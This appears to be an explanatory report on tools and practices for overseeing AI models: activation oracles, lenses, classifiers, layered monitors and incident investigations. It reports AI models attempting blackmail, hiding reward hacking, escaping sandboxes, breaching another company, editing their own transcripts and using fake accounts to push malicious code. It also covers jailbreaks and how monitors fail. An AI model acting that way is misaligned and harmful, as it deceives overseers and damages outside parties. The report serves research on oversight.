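An auditor who already has a question can use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" with placeholders for one or more activations. At each placeholder, the software adds the target model's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, after scaling it to the same length:

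*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle had to identify the instructions given to the target model. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, it had to give the words just before or after the activations. After training, it could answer new kinds of questions, including some about facts that other researchers had trained into the target model and that were not in the prompt.

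An oracle can also guess its answer from the question. If asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian, it can give a plausible yes without finding anything in the activations. An autoencoder's verbalizer isn't given a question, so if it mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often guesses wrong and that they did not train it to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes in a question's wording moved the scores by as much as 10 points.

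### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces a ranked list of single words. It needs no second language model. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in each number of the activation would affect the model's final layer, at that token and all later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts. The averages form a matrix, the Jacobian *J*, which they combine with the model's ordinary last step, the matrix *W* that turns final activations into a score for every word:

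word scores = *W* · norm(*J* *h*)

Apart from the norm, which is a rescaling step, the lens is in effect a linear probe for every word in the vocabulary, with weights taken from the model instead of learned from labelled examples. For example, if the weights were (2, −1) for "fake" and (−1, 1) for "recipe", an activation of (3, 1) would score 5 for "fake" and −2 for "recipe".

The averaging is meant to pick out ideas the model could readily put into words, even if its next output is something else. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a model completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens partway through the layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using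 the pattern shown by the lens.

The researchers applied the same kind of intervention to the blackmail test. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the prompt. With its activations intact, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the patterns for about 30 test-related words, it did so in 13, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model still did not attempt blackmail in most runs, but the absence of any attempts in the original test had depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested.

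A list of words can't contain a persuasive made-up story, but it requires more interpretation from the reader. "Manipulation" might refer to something the model is planning, has noticed in a document or is trying to avoid. The lens also splits ideas such as "prompt injection" into separate words, and it shows mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Some computation doesn't pass through these patterns, so a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might never appear. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest parts of the average and detects intermediate reasoning steps more reliably.

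### Tests on models with planted goals

Researchers can measure how much these tools reveal by planting a secret in a model and checking whether the tools uncover it. The most demanding of these tests used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly scored such recipes higher. An AI agent acting as auditor had to discover why the model behaved this way.

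| What researchers planted | Tool | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A motive to exploit reward models' biases | Autoencoder, used by an auditing agent | Agent found the motive in 12–15% of audits | Under 3% without the autoencoder |
| A secret word the model hints at but never says | Activation oracle | 21% correct | 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool |
| A concealed instruction the model follows | Activation oracle | 59% correct | 52% for the best earlier interpretability tool |
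| A motive to exploit reward models' biases | Jacobian lens | "Reward" or "bias" appeared on all three kinds of prompt | Neither word appeared in a model without the motive |
| Cheating on programming tasks | Jacobian lens | Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared on ordinary coding requests | Almost none appeared in a clean model |

The autoencoder's result is a large improvement, but at least 85% of audits still failed. If each audit had a 12% chance of success, ten independent audits would have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 26% if each had a 3% chance. The company would then have to recognise which report was right. The auditors in these runs had no access to the target's training data. Auditors that could search the data containing the invented documents often found those documents almost at once, and the autoencoder gave them no further help.

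The lens results come from an easier test, because the researchers knew the secret and chose which words to count. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen "reward" and "bias" among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant", and might have overlooked them. The clean models are a valuable control for checking whether the lens finds deception everywhere. But in the cheating model, the suspicious words were already common after it had read documents about cheating, before it learned to cheat in later training. The lens may therefore detect that the concept of cheating is active in a model without showing that the model will cheat.

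In a direct comparison, an auditing agent used either the lens or the autoencoder to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been thinking in six transcripts. It did about equally well with both on four transcripts. On the Russian transcript, it scored 6.0 out of 10 with the lens and 9.9 with the autoencoder, because the lens showed no Russian-related words before "vodka". The correct answers came from the autoencoder study, so the comparison favours the autoencoder, but in this case the faulty training examples support the autoencoder's account.

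Simpler methods remain competitive. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle matched or beat the best method that used only the model's text on two of three kinds of secret, but did worse on the third. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an auditing agent various tools for investigating 56 models with planted behaviours. The agent did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts for the model being audited, and some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent. Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, so the Haiku model, which learned partly from documents, may have been relatively easy to audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

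### Asking the model itself

The easiest way to find out what a model is doing would be to ask it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether eight open models could detect when someone had altered their computation. He gave each model an ordinary benchmark question, changed part of its internal state and asked whether anything had changed. In matched sham runs he did the same without altering anything, so a model that always said yes would do no better than chance.

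None of the models detected changes to their activations better than chance, and their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. Yet in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the change, the activations did contain this information, and a linear probe detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. One model gave the same answer every time but stated lower confidence after real changes (AUROC 0.647).

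These models had at most 15 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. In the Jacobian lens study, a Claude model was told that a thought might have been placed in its activations, and it reported the planted concept about half the time.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) tries to provide the missing method for translating activations into words. It adds a second role, the observer, to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it in the third person. In training, the observer predicted what the assistant would do, or explained a response without seeing the instruction that had shaped it. Because the roles are separate, developers can reward the observer for accuracy alone, without also training it to please users.

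The researchers then tested it on flattery, lying under pressure, cheating on code and similar behaviour that it had not trained on.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Separate model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the ordinary assistant | 0.776 |

The two studies are compatible. Ferrara's main result concerns models that were not trained to report changes to their activations, and when he fine-tuned one to do so, it correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. The questions also differ, because someone who reads a transcript can often tell whether an assistant flattered the user but will find little or no sign in the text of a change to one layer's activations. That may be why even the ordinary assistant scored 0.776 in one study while the models in the other scored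 no better than chance. Both results suggest that ordinary training leaves models poor at reporting on themselves and that specific training can improve this.

It is less certain how much the observer reads from its own computation and how much it infers from the transcript, as an outsider would. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. But both scored well below the separate model that only read the transcript, so the training may have suited them badly. When the methods could reason before answering, the observer lost its lead and roughly matched a transcript monitor.

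The reporter in the diamond vault learned from human judgements that might be mistaken. The observer's training avoids this weakness because researchers check many of its answers against what the assistant does when they run it again. This works for questions about behaviour, such as whether the assistant would change its answer if the user disagreed. Rerunning the assistant can't show why it gave an answer or whether it meant to mislead, so developers must hope that the observer's accuracy about behaviour carries over to those questions.

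## Deployed systems: filters, monitors and human review in use

No one can yet reliably tell what a model intends, so companies that run AI systems aim most of their safeguards at things that are easier to recognise, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon or an agent connecting to a computer it has no legitimate reason to access.

### Filters against dangerous requests

The best practical case for output filters is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, first described in early 2025. These are separate models that check what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. "Constitutional" refers to a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic used to generate training examples.

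NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* reports a test with 10,000 machine-written attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filters reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that the filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from Claude.ai. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 19 extra refusals, but at that rate a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 38,000 extra refusals daily.

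A low average success rate is weak protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 16 attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one success. A more demanding test is whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many requests. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws, found one.

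The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens all traffic with lightweight classifiers and passes only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more computation. It also combines these classifiers with linear probes on the model's activations. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic and needs one-fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier that reads each prompt together with its answer. That baseline is not the 2025 system, so dividing the earlier 23.7% by 40 would not give the new system's overhead.

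People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. No attack produced answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This result does not rule out attacks that worked on some of the questions or got vaguer answers to all of them.

The probes seem to account for much of the reduction in compute. A conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* tests them in a separate experiment, and its main system reduces compute by a factor of only 5.4 relative to the baseline, with a refusal rate of 0.036%. The systems in the two versions may differ in other ways, though.

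Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design, the Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues tested on long prompts. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, compares the two. Anthropic's probes read every layer and judge the prompt and answer together, while Google DeepMind's read one middle layer and judge only the prompt. Anthropic was trying to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind was trying to detect cyberattacks, which are harder to separate from legitimate work, and known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried.

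### Why these filters can work

Anthropic's filters face an easier problem than the worst case in the theorems of Ball and colleagues. Anthropic trained Claude itself, and a usable recipe for a nerve agent is recognisable from its text. An attacker also needs more than one reply, with enough detail to use, and each additional question gives the filters another chance to detect the attempt. The 2026 system also includes probes that read the model's activations, so it is no longer entirely outside the model.

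Both companies built these systems to stop misuse, where the user is the adversary. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that neither system addresses misalignment, including the possibility that training teaches a model to evade a probe. A better weapons filter also would not catch a coding agent that special-cases its tests. Catching that requires monitoring the agent's work, and bad work is usually harder to recognise than instructions for making a weapon.

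### A probe, a stronger model and a person

Monitors for agents can be layered in the same way. A probe that needs little compute scores every action, a stronger model examines the actions the probe flags, and a person reviews those the stronger model also flags. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are bad. The probe catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The stronger model catches 90% of the bad actions it examines and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

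| | Bad actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Taken by the agents | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 9,999 |
| Flagged again by the stronger model | about 86 | about 100 |

If the company used only the probe, people would have to review 10,094 actions, which would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. The second stage leaves 186 actions, which take less than 16 hours. Nearly half of those 186 are bad, so a reviewer has good reason to take each one seriously. With both stages, the company misses about 14 bad actions, 5 because of the probe and the rest because of the stronger model.

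This calculation assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently, meaning that the stronger model is as accurate on actions the probe has flagged as on any others. The assumption hardly matters for the bad actions, because if one stage would catch 95 of the 100 and the other 90, the number that both catch must be between 85 and 90.

For harmless actions, it matters a great deal whether the two stages make the same mistakes. If the stronger model saw all the traffic, it would wrongly flag 9,999 harmless actions. In the worst case, these would be the same 9,999 that the probe flagged, and people would have to examine every one. A smaller overlap is more likely, but would still add a lot of review work. For example, a security engineer's legitimate work might look suspicious to both stages. If the stronger model wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless actions that the probe sent it, people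 would receive 1,000 false alarms instead of 100.

In the last stage, people review the alarms. The next table shows what happens if they dismiss some of the 86 real ones. The bottom row uses the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants accepted a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles. The rate for trained reviewers could be very different.

| Real alarms that reviewers dismiss | Bad actions stopped | Bad actions that go through |
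|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 14 |
| 20% | 68 | 32 |
| 50% | 43 | 57 |
| 73% | 23 | 77 |

A company whose reviewers dismiss half of the real alarms would gain little from a better monitor. Raising the stronger model's catch rate from 90% to 99% would stop about 4 more bad actions, compared with about 21 more if reviewers dismissed only a quarter of the real alarms.

Reviewers are more likely to dismiss alarms when bad actions are rare. If only one action in a million were bad and the monitors were equally accurate, about one in every 118 cases reviewers saw would be a real alarm. Parasuraman and Riley found that people on duty stop heeding alarms under such conditions. Monitors that work well during a wave of attacks can therefore work badly in the months before it, when attacks are rare.

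### Monitoring agents inside the laboratories

Leading AI companies use agents to write much of their own code, and they monitor those agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* covers an analysis of these arrangements by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. According to the article, OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. One of the company's most capable reasoning models reads each session and delivers its review about 30 minutes later.

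SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system covered tens of millions of coding sessions in its first five months. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, set off moderate-severity alerts, and many of those sessions came from OpenAI staff testing the system.

OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, along with others they didn't report. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 30 incidents and the monitor had flagged all 30, OpenAI could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than about 10% of incidents of that kind. But employees only report what they notice, so this result gives little information about how much subtler behaviour both they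 and the monitor miss.

A company's best model, used as the monitor, can follow work that a weaker model would not understand. But it may share the agent's blind spots because the two were trained similarly, or in the worst case favour the agent. Adding a monitor built on an older or unrelated model would reduce this risk, even if it were less capable.

By October 2026, OpenAI had added activation probes to its system for detecting misalignment. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the probes as the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits current traffic, which can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate.

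According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though his team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution fits the tests of natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions often included false details. A false description does less harm if it can only prompt a closer look at a session than if it can clear that session.

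Lindsey wants such monitors because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, does this much better than earlier Claude models.

### Delays, explanations and drift

Monitoring after the fact can limit harm but often can't prevent it. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions during a half-hour delay. Help Net Security notes that at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the monitor's score may arrive after a colleague has reviewed the agent's code or merged it into the main codebase. OpenAI has acknowledged that faster monitoring would improve security and might eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

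Human attention is much scarcer than computation. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week from the monitoring system. At that pace, they would need about six weeks to read about the 186 flagged actions in the earlier example if each had its own summary. The automated layers must therefore do most of the oversight, and people's judgement affects the outcome only if those layers select the summaries that most need human review.

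The agent submits its code with an account of what it did and why. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers argue that people who review the code itself tend to go along with the agent's stated intent once they have read this account, so their review is less independent than it looks. A similar problem appeared in the experiments on explanations. A company could have reviewers look at the code and run their own tests before they read the agent's account.

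As agents write more of the code, tests and documentation in a codebase, reviewers gradually come to judge new work against a standard that agents have largely set. An agent that consistently overlooks one kind of error may also write tests that fail to catch it.

Companies can also weaken their own monitoring through a series of reasonable decisions. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and leave them in place, or remove alarm rules that have never caught anything real. Removing rules is especially risky when they are meant to catch rare events. A rule designed for something that happens once every three years on average has about a 72% chance of catching nothing in its first year, however well it works.

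A new model causes problems as soon as staff start using it, because the monitor still applies rules written for the old one. Someone may then need to withdraw the new model quickly. The researchers found a named role that can approve temporary use before an audit is complete, but no public record of who would reverse that decision.

The analysis draws on what companies have published, so it identifies ways oversight could fail without measuring how often it does, and it may miss internal arrangements that companies have not described. Its methods come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They assume that people are doing their best under pressure, which may not be true of an agent working against its controls.

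*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the documentation for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm from misalignment in wide public use. "There is no substitute for this," it adds. Monitoring is secondary, and mainly gives the company a better view of how its models misbehave. These priorities are sensible, but monitoring is also one of the ways OpenAI would find out that the model's alignment was worse than it thought.

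### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examines the evidence available to investigators afterwards.

OpenAI's reasoning-trace monitor was not running on these agents. In its report on the breach, the company estimates that the monitor it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this estimate after the breach, when it knew which activity mattered, and the security team would still have had to believe the alert. The incident also shows that monitoring 99.9% of coding traffic does not protect against agents running a benchmark outside that traffic.

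Henry reports that the physicist Barak Shoshany said the breach had "disproven" containment and monitoring. The containment did fail, but the monitoring was not switched on, so the breach is better evidence for using monitors than for abandoning them.

Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They had access to a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. These records were enough to reconstruct much of what happened, although METR found that the agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out others it had missed.

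Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's 51-page report did not contain them either. METR could not question the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI told METR was also unavailable to OpenAI's own researchers. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations during or after the breach.

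Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody read it, but he also gives a reason to doubt that reading it would have revealed much. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents in complex environments and reason at length, as this one did. The techniques have improved since, but their best results still come from much simpler tests.

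Activations do not have to be saved when a model runs, because investigators can recompute them later by running the original text through the same model. To do this they need the model's weights and an accurate record of every token. A company that keeps both after an incident can analyze the failure with tools developed later.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

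Anthropic found three of the cases in July by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records to show METR, and found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since it happened in January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses. At five minutes each, a person working full time would need nearly 400 years to read those, so Claude reviewed them in the second stage. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

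The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check, but four is a small number. If the chances of catching each incident were independent, a search with a 50% chance of catching each one would find all four about 6% of the time. The catch rate is therefore probably above half, but it could be well short of 100%. The four incidents also resembled one another, since they all came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weaker evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incidents.

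### What activations can add to an investigation

A third investigation concerned a hacking exercise that UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it tried to exploit human code review by using fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

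Both organisations judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because the models recognised the test.

The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how far to trust the newer models, but counting bad runs can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict fewer. Traces help if the model mentions the test; otherwise, investigators have to look for signs of recognition in the activations. Ideally, they would also remove those signs to see whether the behaviour returns, as Anthropic's researchers did with the blackmail test.

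Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find such signs in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, using natural language autoencoders. This is the clearest example so far of an assessment of a commercial model using information from its activations that its text had not supplied.

Lindsey says his interpretability team has invested heavily in investigations that include both of Anthropic's incident reports. He argues that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decisions. But Anthropic found its four incidents by searching text, and the investigators at OpenAI worked from transcripts. For now, activations seem more useful for explaining known incidents than for finding unknown ones.

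### Over-reliance in everyday use

Outside the laboratory, the broadest evidence on over-trust comes from incident reports. Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection. They used three language models to classify whether each incident involved people relying on an AI system without adequate checking, and counted only the incidents on which all three agreed. One of the researchers checked the models' classifications. The number of over-reliance incidents rose as AI spread, while their share of all incidents did not decline over the decade.

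Requiring all three models to agree probably makes the count too low. If each model recognised 90% of the true cases and their mistakes were independent, all three would agree on only 73%. Two of the models came from the same company, so their mistakes probably overlapped, which would make the undercount smaller. Hindsight may inflate the count, because checking that seemed adequate at the time can look careless after something goes wrong.

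The rising number does not show that people have become more trusting. More people use AI each year, and more journalists write about its failures, so the number would rise even if each user were as careful as before. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how often people relied on AI, including when it worked, but the database contains only failures.

In a well-known failure from 2023 that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, lawyers gave a court a brief with six citations to cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were. Searching a legal database would have shown within minutes that they did not exist.

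This failure was discovered because the opposing lawyers had a strong reason to look up the cases and could easily do so. Few mistakes meet both conditions. If a model leaves out the most helpful precedent, the brief may contain no false statements, and the client may lose without anyone knowing why. Incident collections therefore probably overrepresent invented facts relative to omissions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also describe effects that take longer to appear. People who hand a task to an AI for years may lose the skill to do it, and with it the ability to notice when the AI does it badly. If many hospitals or banks buy the same system, they may all accept the same mistake at once. An hour-long experiment can't measure either effect, and an incident report usually describes a single event.

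Permission requests are another possible source of evidence. Coding agents often ask before they run a command, and many let users approve whole classes of commands in advance. Companies can easily count these advance approvals, but the count is hard to interpret because approving everything carries little risk on a spare machine with no important files. Records of individual approvals can also mislead. A user who clicks "approve" two hundred times without reading takes as much risk as if the agent had never asked, but the company's records show two hundred human checks. It would be better to measure how often people approve commands they would have rejected after careful reading, though someone would have to review the commands afterward.

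### Failures that nobody noticed

None of this evidence shows how many failures went undetected, because monitor alerts, employee reports and public databases include only cases that someone or something caught. AISI acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

Auditing a random sample of the traffic that passed every check would in principle reveal the misses, but the sample must be very large when misses are rare. In the example with a million actions, about 14 bad ones got past the monitors. An auditor who examined 10,000 of the actions that passed, chosen at random, would have about an 87% chance of finding none of the bad ones. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to examine roughly 190,000. Concentrating on actions that scored just below the alarm threshold would be more efficient, but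 would overlook bad actions that the probe scored as entirely harmless.

Simulated attacks avoid this problem because the testers know how many they planted. If a monitor catches 45 of 50, its catch rate for such attacks is about 90%. The figure applies to real failures only as far as they resemble the simulated ones.

Outsiders may notice things that a company's own staff have stopped looking for, as Anthropic's preparations for METR suggest. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports a measure of how well Anthropic oversees its agents' actions. The company also plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Their presence would make the published figures easier to believe, but they would still need a way to recognise a failure that the monitors had passed as normal work.

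## Expert judgement: what researchers, companies and lawyers propose

Companies have to choose which kinds of oversight to build before anyone can measure how well those methods will work on future models, so they rely on the judgement of specialists. Most of these specialists expect current methods to weaken, but they disagree about what to do instead.

### Interviews with 25 experts

*Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026 by Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI, draws on a literature review, their own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. It covers five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its reasoning traces, its internal activations and circuits, the way it stores memories, and training that makes it more honest.

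For each source, they asked which properties of current models make it useful and how those properties could disappear. For example, current systems store their memories as text, which a monitor can read. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers, or their weights might keep changing between uses. If the weights kept changing, an audit done before release would no longer fully describe the model in use.

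UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the findings, reports more than twenty such pathways. In a LessWrong post, lead author Jordan Taylor explains that a rating of "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research.

A long list of pathways is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of these pathways share a cause, the growing ability of models. If twenty pathways were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring, there would be an 88% chance of at least one, but if they all had the same cause, the chance could be as low as 10%. The forecast therefore depends more on the pathways that the researchers consider likely individually.

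Taylor's personal view of the present is fairly positive. He thinks people can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave and find hidden goals that a model is aware of having. Flaws that the model is unaware of, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour), are much harder to find.

Interviews like these can reveal problems that companies have not published and show which assumptions specialists dispute, but they can't establish how likely a failure is. People who work on oversight may worry about failures more than other AI researchers do, and the 25 interviewees are not a random sample. The ratings and recommendations are the institute's own, and Taylor notes that the interviewees may not all endorse the recommendations. His post advertises jobs on the teams that study these problems, so the institute has some interest in other people taking the problems seriously.

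By December 2026, the institute's measurements had moved in the direction it forecast. Newer models solved harder problems without a reasoning trace, controlled their traces better and got past actions-only monitors more often. The last result is the hardest to reconcile with the May report, which treated actions-only monitoring as a minimum level of oversight, at least where harmful actions are obvious. Seven months is too short to test most of the forecast, and an institute tends to measure what it already worries about. However, OpenAI and Anthropic reported similar changes in their own models.

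### What the experts disagree about

Experts disagree about whether latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in its activations instead of in text, will replace current designs. GPT-6 Astra's reported looped design, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls recurrent depth, is a step in this direction. It supports the view of the experts who expect the change, but doesn't settle the question because Astra still writes reasoning traces.

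They also disagree about how far models will develop concepts that people don't have. People couldn't label the examples needed to train a probe for such a concept, and there would be no ordinary word for an activation verbalizer to use.

Another dispute concerns honeypots, staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. A model may behave well in one only because it recognised the test, or behave badly only because it was playing along with the story. Honeypots are therefore most informative when researchers can change whether the model believes the scene is real, as Anthropic's researchers did in the blackmail test.

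The experts also disagree on whether developers can prevent harm by watching a model's actions and blocking or reversing the suspicious ones. If they can, a developer could use a model without first establishing that it is aligned. The answer probably depends on the action, since a company can undo a change to its code but not a leak of customer records.

Finally, they disagree about whether a model trained to be honest about itself will stay honest in real use. It might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training.

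### Keeping the reasoning readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that argued for searching traces, made a modest request of developers, that they consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) is more specific. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, and it recommends four norms:

- develop standard tests of monitorability and publish the results for each model;
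- all else equal, do not train traces to "look nice";
- all else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until interpretability offers similar insight;
- use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures, which might mean giving up a slight gain in ability that would make traces much harder to read.

Baker and colleagues found in an experiment that a model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, which is good evidence for the norm against training a model's reasoning traces.

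For the same reason, the Forum does not recommend that companies publish raw traces. If the public could read them, developers would be under pressure to tidy them up. For example, if a model's traces sometimes contained rude remarks about users, training the remarks away might also teach the model to be less open about its plans.

This argument is reasonable, but withholding traces also benefits the companies, because competitors can train their own models on published ones. It also doesn't justify withholding traces from outside evaluators, who can read them in confidence and don't need a cleaned-up version.

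The Forum acknowledges that other considerations may override its norms. For example, process supervision, in which developers reward a model for the individual steps of its reasoning, might make models safer even though it involves training the trace. The words "all else equal" also leave companies a great deal of freedom. Seven months after the Forum advised members to prefer architectures that depend on written reasoning, the press reported that OpenAI, one of its founders, was using recurrent depth. OpenAI could answer that other considerations outweighed the advice.

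Competition makes it hard for developers to keep such norms voluntarily. A developer that gives up a more capable design alone loses the added capability, while everyone shares the benefit of safer AI. This is an argument for government action. Delaney, Guest and Araujo support such action for other reasons in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They expect trace monitoring to become more important to public safety and national security as companies use AI in higher-stakes settings.

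Taylor and colleagues extend the idea beyond traces. They want developers to keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, and to choose sources that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones they train on. If a developer trains a model against one trace monitor, a second trace monitor would be a poor check on the result, and a probe not used in training would be a better one.

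### Monitoring what models do not write down

The interpretability team at Anthropic is preparing for reasoning traces to become less useful. Lindsey says the team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and predicting how training will shape a model's alignment.

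Lindsey has a stake in interpretability being important, but he is moving his team away from the goal it was best known for, which researchers rarely do without good reason. His position is also compatible with that of the Forum, which wants to preserve traces until interpretability can match them. He wants better interpretability because traces may not last that long.

Outside evaluators can't use these methods unless developers let them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the organisation AVERI, asks developers to give evaluators raw traces, intermediate activations, the ability to fine-tune models, and versions of the models with fewer safeguards. If a company can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Its general rule is that outsiders should get the same access as the company's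 own evaluators had, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

Apollo's best evidence comes from its work with OpenAI on o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being evaluated from the model's traces, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. The experiment required editing the trace partway through, which an evaluator who could only send prompts and read answers couldn't have done.

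Apollo also cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5% and stated awareness at 0.8%. The 6.5% figure is less certain than the o3 result because it depends partly on an activation verbalizer, a kind of tool that often gets details wrong.

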